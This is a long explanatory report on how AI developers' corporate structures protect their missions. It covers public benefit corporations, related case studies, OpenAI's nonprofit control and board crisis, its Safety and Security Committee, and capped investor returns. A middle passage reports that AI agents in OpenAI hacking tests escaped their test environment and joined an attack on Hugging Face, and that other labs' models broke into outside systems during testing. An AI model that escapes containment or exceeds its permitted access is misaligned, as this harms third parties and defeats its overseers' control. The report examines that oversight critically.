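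The limits of the duty matter especially to Anthropic, because the duty is the company's fallback if the trust loses its power. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the special share that elects most of the board. But the new holder could elect directors who weighed the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests very differently, and a court would be unlikely to object under the standard that Cook applied.

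### What happened under pressure

Few PBCs are publicly listed, and the Associated Press describes all of them as much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. They are too few to show reliably whether the form costs shareholders money, and none has had a well-known dispute over its public benefit. Some of the most instructive cases involve companies with related safeguards.

Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, was a certified B Corp, which is easy to confuse with a PBC. B Corp certification is a private label from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental practices, while PBC status is a legal form written into a company's charter. A company can have either without the other, and it can give up the certification without asking its shareholders or changing its charter.

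Etsy earned its B Lab certification in 2012 and listed its shares in 2015. By 2017 investors were complaining about its costs and share price. That spring the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and the company cut a large part of its workforce. B Lab's rules required Etsy to become a PBC to keep the certification. In November 2017 Etsy announced that it would not convert and would let the certification lapse. According to CNA, one reason was legal uncertainty. Conversion would also have needed a supermajority shareholder vote, a requirement Delaware dropped in 2020.

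B Lab insisted on its condition, but it could only withdraw a label that Etsy had decided it did not need. The investors' pressure and Etsy's decision to drop the certification came within months of each other, but that does not prove that one caused the other. Etsy's legal worries were reasonable at the time, because no court had yet interpreted the PBC statute, and none would for nearly nine more years.

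**Veeva Systems.** Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, went public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and converted to a PBC in 2021, Boston 25 News reports. Its shareholders approved the change by an overwhelming majority. Management proposed it while the business was doing well, and no activist or hostile bidder had forced the decision. Nobody is known to have sued over the balancing duty since. Veeva is good evidence that investors will accept the form when it seems to cost them little, but it doesn't show how they would react if the board gave up a large profit for the public benefit.

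The French food company Danone is the clearest example of investors removing a leader closely associated with a mission. Its chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, had championed making it an *entreprise à mission*, a French status that resembles the PBC. Shareholders approved the change in June 2020 by a majority of about 99 per cent. The company wrote social and environmental goals into its articles and set up a committee to monitor progress towards them.

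Danone's shares had lagged its rivals', and within months two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, were campaigning for new leadership. Bluebell complained that Faber had struck the wrong balance between sustainability and shareholder returns. The board removed him as chairman and chief executive in March 2021, less than nine months after the vote.

The mission committee could review how Danone pursued its goals, but it had no say over who ran the company. Nobody managed to use the new status to save Faber's job, and it is not obvious that anyone should have, since a mission does not entitle a chief executive to keep his post despite poor results. Danone kept its mission status after he left. Investors could leave that status in place and still replace the person who decided what it meant in practice. Shareholders could do the same at a Delaware PBC where ordinary shareholders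 elect the board.

**Ben & Jerry's.** The American ice-cream maker had a much stronger safeguard. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, the merger agreement made an independent board responsible for the brand's social mission and left Unilever in control of finance and operations. The independent directors chose most of their own successors and could sue Unilever if it broke the agreement.

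In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, who continued selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, but a federal judge in New York refused to block the sale, finding that the board had not shown irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about the war in Gaza, and it later alleged that Unilever had removed the brand's chief executive over his support for its activism. Unilever denied wrongdoing.

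Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the brand's parent. That month Magnum introduced new governance rules for the independent board, including a nine-year limit on service. Under those rules the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other long-serving members could not stay. The board entered 2026 without some of the people who had led its fight, and its second lawsuit was still undecided.

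The agreement had given the independent board real influence for two decades, and the board used its right to sue to obtain a settlement from Unilever at least once. No one has achieved as much with a PBC's balancing duty. But Unilever controlled the money and could act first, so the board had to ask a court to undo what the company had already done. Such a contract also has to specify who can change the rules for choosing the independent board's members, because an owner that can remove them has less need to win disputes with them.

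Inflection AI, a PBC that made a chatbot called Pi, is the case closest to the leading AI developers, and it involved no dispute. The company raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft and other investors in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the company's roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection survived under new management and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

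The pressure on Inflection was mostly financial, because it was competing with far richer companies and had no large source of revenue. Its safeguard was the balancing duty, which no shareholder is known to have invoked. The investors had little reason to, since they reportedly got their money back with a modest profit, and Pi's users had no standing to enforce it. Britain's competition regulator treated the deal as a merger and cleared it, but its remit was to protect competition, not Inflection's public benefit.

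Even a willing plaintiff would have struggled, because the board could have argued that licensing the models and letting the staff leave was a sensible way to rescue some value from a business that could not keep up. A judge applying the test in section 365 would very probably have accepted that. The balancing duty also binds only the directors of the company that adopts it. Researchers can resign at any time, and the engineers who left Inflection went to work for an ordinary corporation whose directors had no such duty.

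## Nonprofit parents: how a charity controls an AI company

In most PBCs, only shareholders can enforce the mission. OpenAI also has a nonprofit parent, meaning a charity that controls a commercial company, usually by choosing its directors. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors must pursue its charitable purpose, so it can lawfully make a company it controls give up profits that ordinary investors would want. Whether it does so depends on who sits on the charity's board and whether anyone holds them to that purpose.

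### From charitable purpose to company board

A charity's certificate of incorporation states its purpose, which for OpenAI is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charity's directors owe a fiduciary duty to further that purpose, and they may not pay out the charity's profits the way a company pays its shareholders. They use the charity's rights in the company to choose its directors, who appoint and supervise the chief executive. If the charity's directors neglect the purpose, the state attorney general can sue them.

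State attorneys general oversee charities because a charity's beneficiaries are usually too many, or too vaguely defined, to sue for themselves. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets there, so two attorneys general oversee OpenAI.

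Few people besides the attorney general can sue. California allows a charity's own directors and officers to do so, along with people who have a property or contractual interest in its assets and anyone the attorney general authorizes. The people the charity is supposed to help are not on that list, and donors who gave without conditions usually have no claim either. Musk, an early donor, got his suit against OpenAI to trial in 2026, which is unusual. The IRS can penalize insiders who enrich themselves at a charity's expense, but it does not judge how well the charity pursues its mission.

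Relying on one public official has drawbacks. Attorneys general in both states are elected politicians with many other duties, and judges defer to charity directors about as much as to company directors. The state may also have an interest in the company's growth. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General's Office (2025) opens by noting the thousands of jobs the company generates in the state, and its first term keeps the headquarters there. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that investment in AI, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, has since helped move California's budget from deficit to surplus.

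Under charity law, an attorney general supervises the charity, not the company it controls. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had opposed the original plan, argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the charity's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission. But the attorney general would then have to prove that the charity's directors had failed in their oversight, which is harder than proving that the company had done something dangerous.

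### The first structure and the dismissal of Sam Altman

When OpenAI created its commercial arm in 2019, investors bought interests with capped returns and got no vote on who ran the business. The charity controlled the entity that managed the business, so on paper the charity's board had full control. Only a minority of the directors could have a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

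On 17 November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss Altman as chief executive. It had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders made the decision, and they also removed Altman from the board and Brockman as chairman. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

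The four directors were entitled to dismiss the chief executive. A board can normally do so whenever it likes, provided it gives him what his contract entitles him to, and the four were a majority. They did not have to consult the staff or the investors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and heard the news only shortly before the public did. Because the directors' duty was to the mission, they could even have accepted the collapse of the company if they honestly believed that this would serve humanity. Toner reportedly said so to OpenAI's executives.

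But the directors could not make anyone stay. Brockman resigned the same day. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, soon signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many employees also stood to lose money, because Altman's removal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

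On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him.

No court or shareholder vote had overruled the directors. They could have refused to give way, but the charity would then probably have controlled a company with very few staff, while the same researchers built similar systems at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to pursue OpenAI's mission. That would have been a poor outcome even for a board that cared only about the mission.

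The episode is much weaker evidence of what happens when safety and profit conflict. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors had also given the staff almost no reason to side with them. A board that had documented a specific danger, chosen a successor and spoken to Microsoft beforehand might have lasted longer, though its employees would still have been free to leave.

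### The control terms of October 2025

In the October 2025 recapitalization, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC) with its own board, under the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments. Not For Private Gain counts 20 of them. California's agreement is a signed memorandum with the nonprofit, and Delaware's is a statement of no objection. Together, the two documents make up the restructuring agreements.

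The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares called Class N. As long as it holds these shares, it has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. It kept only 26 per cent of the company, but it would still choose every director if it owned far less. Fortune (2026) reported that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control", but that figure is the share of the company that others own.

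Its power to remove directors is not exclusive. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove them, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The coalition worries that investors could use this against directors who take the mission too seriously. For now they would find it difficult. If votes follow ownership and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other side needs

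$$\frac{66.7}{100 - 26} \approx 90\%$$

of all the remaining shares. Microsoft holds 27 per cent of the company, so nobody could reach that figure without its support, and the Foundation would then choose the replacements. The required share falls as new investors dilute the Foundation's stake.

The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue more Class N shares, among other things. These rights last only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and under the agreement the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up.

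#### The duty on safety and security

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, such as prices or lobbying, the ordinary balancing duty applies. In the earlier example of a profitable model that needs three more months of testing, an OpenAI director would breach the mission-only duty by voting to release it at once for the sake of investors' returns, but not by voting the same way because she believes the model will do humanity more good than harm.

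The rule therefore restricts directors' reasons, which are hard to prove, but does not rule out any particular decision. A director might also argue that the company's revenue pays for research the mission requires. Under the agreement she could count that revenue only as a means to the mission, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether she had counted it that way. In a review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the company has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security issues.

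The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The PBC and the Foundation must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution setting out the committee's authority is public.

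#### Two boards with mostly the same members

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings as an observer. In early September 2026, the Foundation's other nine directors all sat on the PBC's board as well, so a Foundation decision on whether to replace the PBC's directors would be made mostly by those same directors.

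Some overlap between the boards is normal, since a parent usually puts its own people on a subsidiary's board, where they learn more about the business than outsiders would. Not For Private Gain warns that directors who serve on both boards may become loyal mainly to the company, which would make the power to replace them meaningless. The coalition says six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for instance, chairs both boards and runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The agreements require most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board itself decides which ones qualify. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.

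The agreements also required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who does not sit on the PBC's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. He joined the SSC and attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

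Christiano's appointment plainly satisfies Delaware's version of the commitment, which requires two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the PBC's board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to the chair. Read literally, that could require someone who was already a director in October 2025 to leave the PBC's board. Even critics have not insisted on this reading. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards.

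Christiano may have more influence on the committee than in votes of the full board. He writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asks the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but this is difficult while the committee's work stays private.

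#### Notice and reporting

The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change in the PBC's control or mission, or to a reduction in the Foundation's own Class N rights. In California, the 21 days do not start until the notice is complete, and the state can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. The notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court, but no power to veto these changes.

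Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission committee must be available to meet them twice a year. San Francisco's Superior Court hears disputes under the California agreement, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy.

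The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's certificate of incorporation. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but points out that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate. Fortune found that the nonprofit had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. However, a summary on a tax form does not amend the certificate, and the agreements preserve the mission as the certificate states it.

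The PBC must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first one around late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. The agreement gives no exact date, but a year is the natural reading of "annually". OpenAI had not published a report by September, and there is no public sign that it has since. The coalition had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what counts as a safety decision and when the SSC had delayed models.

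### The committee's record

The best evidence that the SSC has changed OpenAI's conduct comes from Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's questions had delayed a release on many other occasions. He also testified that the company had not resisted, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain.

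This is sworn testimony that people with a duty only to the mission held up commercial products, and hardly any such evidence exists for other AI developers. However, the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Some delays may predate the restructuring agreements, since the committee already existed in 2024. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee's authority, or that it has not yet asked for anything expensive.

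The power to delay a model is also much more practical than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Employees are unlikely to threaten to resign over a few more weeks of testing, and the committee can order delays repeatedly without putting the company at risk. In 2023 the board could not have resolved its concerns with a similar request that left Altman in his job, because its complaint was about him.

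The committee's power to halt releases does not protect against harm that models cause during testing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

The committee oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models, so its remit covered the testing. The coalition Not For Private Gain lists several decisions that it believes fell within that remit, including how to supervise the tests and how soon to resume them after earlier trouble. In late June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The coalition does not know whether anyone told the committee about these warnings.

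If the committee knew and let the tests continue, its judgment failed. If it didn't, the restructuring agreements may be part of the reason. They entitle Kolter to the information the PBC's board receives, including anything on safety, but not expressly to warnings that managers never pass on to that board. He could ask for more under the committee's general oversight powers, but only if he knew what to ask for.

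This is why the coalition is worried about staffing. The committee's directors are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor testified at the trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The safety researchers do work at the PBC, but if Taylor meant that the PBC is also responsible for overseeing them, that is hard to reconcile with the agreements.

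The committee may well have help that outsiders cannot see, since the PBC must give the Foundation whatever staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could also pay for its own investigators. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If the committee is short of staff, the directors have chosen not to use their right to the PBC's help. Staff borrowed from the PBC would add expertise, but they would be checking their own employer's work.

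The Foundation's wealth depends on the PBC's value, and it will receive more shares if the price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The agreements forbid committee members to consider shareholders' financial interests in their safety decisions, but the charity they serve is one of the largest shareholders, and its grants would grow with the share price.

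OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had also published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He objected that California was singling OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organizations' systems during tests, which gives his objection some support, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. His answer doesn't address what the committee knew before July.

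### What the attorneys general have done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September 2026, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told his investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. His office still accused the company of leaving detailed questions unanswered, the Los Angeles Times reported. The quarterly meetings were supposed to give the state timely information about OpenAI's operations. Bonta's use of a subpoena suggests that they had not given him enough, although investigators often prefer evidence that a company is legally obliged to produce.

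The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC. However, the laws cited on its first page cover unfair competition and public nuisance, and the state could use them against a company that no charity controls. Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of endangering people outside the company.

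He probably had practical reasons to choose these laws. He does not have to show that the Foundation's directors acted in bad faith or thought about investors' returns, and unfair competition law carries fines, unlike the 2025 agreement. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every person the company misled would produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order to change its testing practices could matter more than the fines or the lost profits. Any fine on the Foundation would come out of money it holds for the public.

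No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the case. Bonta blames the attack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If he can prove that, the same evidence could support a claim that the PBC's directors broke their duty to consider only the mission.

Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Delaware was not among them. Its attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said after the recapitalization that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public". No public record shows that she has gone to court over the restructuring agreements, even though she represents the charity's beneficiaries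 under Delaware law.

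## Capped returns for investors

OpenAI capped its investors' returns from 2019 until its recapitalization in October 2025. Its contracts limited what each investor could receive, and everything above those limits belonged to the nonprofit. The recapitalization replaced that claim with the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake. A cap determines who gets the money a company makes, while a nonprofit parent determines who runs the company, so a developer could adopt either one alone.

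### The order of payment

An investor who puts in an amount *I* at a multiple *m* can receive at most *m* × *I* over the life of the investment. Once every investor has reached this limit, all further payments go to the mission holder. When OpenAI announced its scheme, TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment at a multiple of 100, which could return at most $1 billion.

The company does not have to pay investors as much as the cap allows. OpenAI warned its investors that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research.

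OpenAI (2019) capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. It negotiated each investor's cap separately, capped employees' returns too, and expected later investors to accept lower caps. Microsoft, which invested that July, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019).

OpenAI did not publish the later caps. The best evidence about them emerged in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, as reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put Microsoft's maximum return at $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, or about seven times, which fits OpenAI's promise of lower multiples. Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion before everyone with a capped share reached their limit. Up to $6.08 billion of that would have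 gone to the nonprofit, which was also entitled to whatever was left after that.

But the same terms loosened the cap. From 2025 Microsoft's limit was to rise by 20 per cent a year, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it in full. Ignoring inflation and any payments, four increases would have raised it to about $191 billion and ten to about $570 billion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, pointed out that such increases would reduce what was left for the nonprofit. Reports of the 20 per cent increase had appeared in 2023, but OpenAI had not acknowledged it, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that tracked the caps.

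Investors had a reasonable argument for an increase, because a fixed multiple ignores time. Receiving seven times the original investment amounts to a return of about 48 per cent a year over five years, but only about 10 per cent a year over twenty. However, a limit that grows at 20 per cent a year is closer to a generous interest rate than to a cap. The nonprofit would have received its leftover share only if OpenAI's payments to investors eventually caught up with the rising limit.

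### Cap or shares: a worked comparison

Suppose that all the caps add up to a fixed $500 billion, and ignore taxes, debts and the nonprofit's own capped share. If the company pays out a total of *D* billion dollars over its life, the nonprofit receives

$$\max(0,\; D - 500)$$

under the cap, and 0.26*D* if it owns 26 per cent of the ordinary shares instead. The two amounts are equal when

$$D - 500 = 0.26D, \quad \text{so} \quad D = \frac{500}{0.74} \approx 676.$$

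| Total paid out ($ billion) | Nonprofit's money under the cap ($ billion) | Nonprofit's money with 26% of the shares ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 52 |
| 500 | 0 | 130 |
| 676 | 176 | 176 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 260 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 2,600 |

The total of the caps in October 2025 is unknown. If it was $275 billion, as under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would receive more under the cap than from its shares once payouts passed about $372 billion. If it was $1 trillion, payouts would have to pass about $1.35 trillion. At payouts of $10 trillion, the nonprofit would receive several times more under the cap than from its shares in all three cases.

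Raising more money affects the nonprofit's share under both capped returns and ordinary equity. If the company raises another $100 billion from investors with a cap of seven times, those investors must receive $700 billion before the nonprofit gets anything more. If it instead sells $100 billion of ordinary shares when it is worth $1 trillion before the sale, the nonprofit's stake falls from 26 per cent to about 23.6 per cent. Because OpenAI needs so much capital, the amount that capped investors must receive first could keep rising.

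The cap is much better for a mission concerned with extreme success. In 2019 OpenAI said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely that puts OpenAI's value at $30.9 trillion, using the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about AGI. On the $500 billion assumption, the nonprofit would receive $30.4 trillion under the cap and about $8 trillion from its shares. Nobody should treat $30.9 trillion as a forecast, but the cap was designed for outcomes of roughly this kind. (The windfall clause, a proposed promise by AI firms to give away part of any extreme profits, is aimed at them too.)

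How much the nonprofit gave up also depends heavily on how likely extreme success was, so putting the company's current valuation into the formula doesn't show that the cap was worthless. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion at the recapitalization, and a certain payout of that size would leave the nonprofit with nothing under the cap. But if the company instead had a one in twenty chance of paying out $10 trillion and would otherwise pay nothing, the average payout would still be $500 billion. The nonprofit's right to the excess would then be worth $475 billion on average, compared with $130 billion for the shares.

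One clear advantage of the shares is that the Foundation can use them now. Under the cap, it might have waited decades for its first large payment. Taylor said the recapitalization gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and Not For Private Gain, although critical of the deal, counts being able to spend money sooner as a real benefit. If the Foundation wants to fund safety research while developers are still building AGI, $10 billion today may do more good than a trillion dollars afterwards.

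OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation's warrant, its right to extra shares after a tenfold price rise, grants more shares as the price climbs further. This restores some of the reward for extreme success, though OpenAI has not disclosed how much. To match the cap at a $10 trillion valuation, the Foundation would need 95 per cent of the company. The company would have to issue it nearly 14 new shares for every existing share, and it is hard to imagine investors agreeing to that.

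### What a cap does to incentives

A cap makes investors less keen to gamble on an enormous payoff. A developer might have to choose between a cautious plan that will certainly pay out $400 billion and a reckless one with a 10 per cent chance of $10 trillion and a 90 per cent chance of nothing. Investors who own 74 per cent of ordinary shares expect $296 billion from the cautious plan and $740 billion from the reckless one. If they instead receive all returns up to a cap of $500 billion, they expect $400 billion from the cautious plan and only $50 billion from the reckless one, so they should prefer the cautious plan.

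The nonprofit has the opposite financial interest. It gets nothing from the cautious plan and $950 billion on average from the reckless one. The old cap therefore gave the nonprofit an even stronger financial reason to gamble than the warrant does, and its directors' duty to the mission was the only restraint.

Until investors reach the cap, they want revenue as much as they would in any other company. In the simple model above, they receive every dollar up to the cap, compared with 74 cents of each dollar as ordinary shareholders. A three-month delay for safety testing therefore costs them at least as much as it would without a cap.

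Court documents reported by the technology news site GeekWire show this pressure at OpenAI. In February 2021, while negotiating a new investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, then a vice president, noted that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that OpenAI needed to reach that figure to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion.

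Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud computing than from the investment.

Hood's second point applies to any capped investor that also does business with the company. A cap on investment returns does not limit what the investor earns as a supplier or licensee. For example, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft under their revenue-sharing deal fell outside the old caps. Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* describes the separate limit on those payments that the two companies agreed on in 2026.

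### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

OpenAI's main argument was that the cap made it too hard to raise money. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because the company could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity", and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that if it fell behind such companies, developers without a charitable mission would control AGI.

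Independent reporting supports part of this. GeekWire reports that a financing led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the recapitalization by the end of 2025. But OpenAI had already raised $6.6 billion in 2024, while the cap was still in place, in what Fortune (2024) called the largest venture capital round in history. Investors in that round may have expected OpenAI to remove the cap, so their participation doesn't show that they were happy with it.

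Critics reply that investors will always prefer a bigger share of the profits, so their preference cannot by itself justify taking profits from a charity. Not For Private Gain had listed the cap among the safeguards that protected OpenAI's mission. After the recapitalization, the coalition said the exchange was a loss for the public unless the charity's new stake and warrant were together worth about as much as its old rights, which it thought unlikely. It could not be sure, because OpenAI had not disclosed the full terms of the warrant or the details of the caps.

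The change benefited existing investors as well as new ones. Advisor Perspectives (2025) noted that early backers such as Khosla Ventures and Peter Thiel stood to benefit more than SoftBank, which had invested at a much higher price and was unlikely to make 100 times its $30 billion. Microsoft's 27 per cent stake was worth about $135 billion at the October 2025 valuation, more than the $92 billion limit in the 2023 memo, even after raising that limit once by 20 per cent. Hood's view that the cap hardly constrained anyone may have been right in 2019, but it was out of date by October 2025.

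OpenAI could have tried to sell ordinary shares to new investors while holding existing investors to the terms they had accepted. But Microsoft, whose profits the cap limited, could have blocked this or any other replacement of the cap. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, major decisions, including changes to the structure, needed the consent of investors who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of it. The nonprofit could in principle have refused as well, but doing so would have put the SoftBank money at risk.

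OpenAI's argument could still be right if removing the cap made success much more likely. In the worked example, a $10 trillion outcome gives the nonprofit $9.5 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from its shares without it. Removing the cap would have to make that outcome about 3.7 times as likely, for instance by raising the chance from 5 per cent to 18 per cent, to leave the nonprofit equally well off on average. This calculation covers only money, and OpenAI would add that the mission also benefits if a careful developer stays at the frontier. But that argument depends on OpenAI being more careful than its rivals, and its need for capital is not evidence that it is.

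No OpenAI investor is known to have reached its cap before the company abolished the caps. The nonprofit therefore gave up its right to returns above the caps before anyone could find out whether investors would have handed over the money.

### Dividend caps and redeemable shares outside AI

British law caps what investors can earn from a community interest company (CIC), and the company and its investors cannot negotiate the cap away. A CIC, a form available since 2005, is a limited company whose activities must benefit a community. It can pay ordinary investors no more than 35 per cent of its distributable profits as dividends and must keep the rest for its community purpose. An asset lock stops it from transferring property for less than market value, except to a charity or another CIC, or for the community's benefit. If the company closes, its shareholders get back at most what they paid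 for their shares, and any surplus goes to a body with a similar lock.

Because the CIC's cap is a percentage of profits, it sets no total at which payments to investors stop. On $10 trillion of distributable profits, investors could receive $3.5 trillion, seven times as much as in the worked example of OpenAI's cap. But a CIC keeps most of its profit for the community from the start, rather than only after investors have collected hundreds of billions of dollars.

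The CIC's rules are also much harder to remove. A CIC cannot turn itself into an ordinary company, and a public regulator can investigate it, replace its directors or sue on its behalf. The government can still change the rules, and in 2014 it abolished a second limit, on the dividend for each share, because the limit was discouraging investment. OpenAI gave much the same reason for dropping its own cap in 2025, but CICs are still subject to the 35 per cent limit and the asset lock. No leading AI developer is a CIC, and a developer that needed tens of billions of dollars from shareholders would probably struggle to raise the money on those terms.

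In a steward-owned firm, control stays with people tied to the business, and nobody can sell that control for private gain. Some of these firms cap returns by buying their investors out. An investor might pay €1 million for non-voting shares that the company will redeem for €3 million. If the company buys back a tenth of the shares each year, the investor has received the full €3 million after ten years and has no further claim on the business. OpenAI's capped investors, by contrast, kept their interests in the company for as long as it put off paying them, and Microsoft kept its veto.

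Redemption depends on a company making enough profit to buy the shares back. That suits a steady business with modest capital needs. An AI developer that spends more than it earns would have to redeem its old investors' shares with money from new investors, who would then expect a return too.

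## Turning nonprofits into for-profit companies

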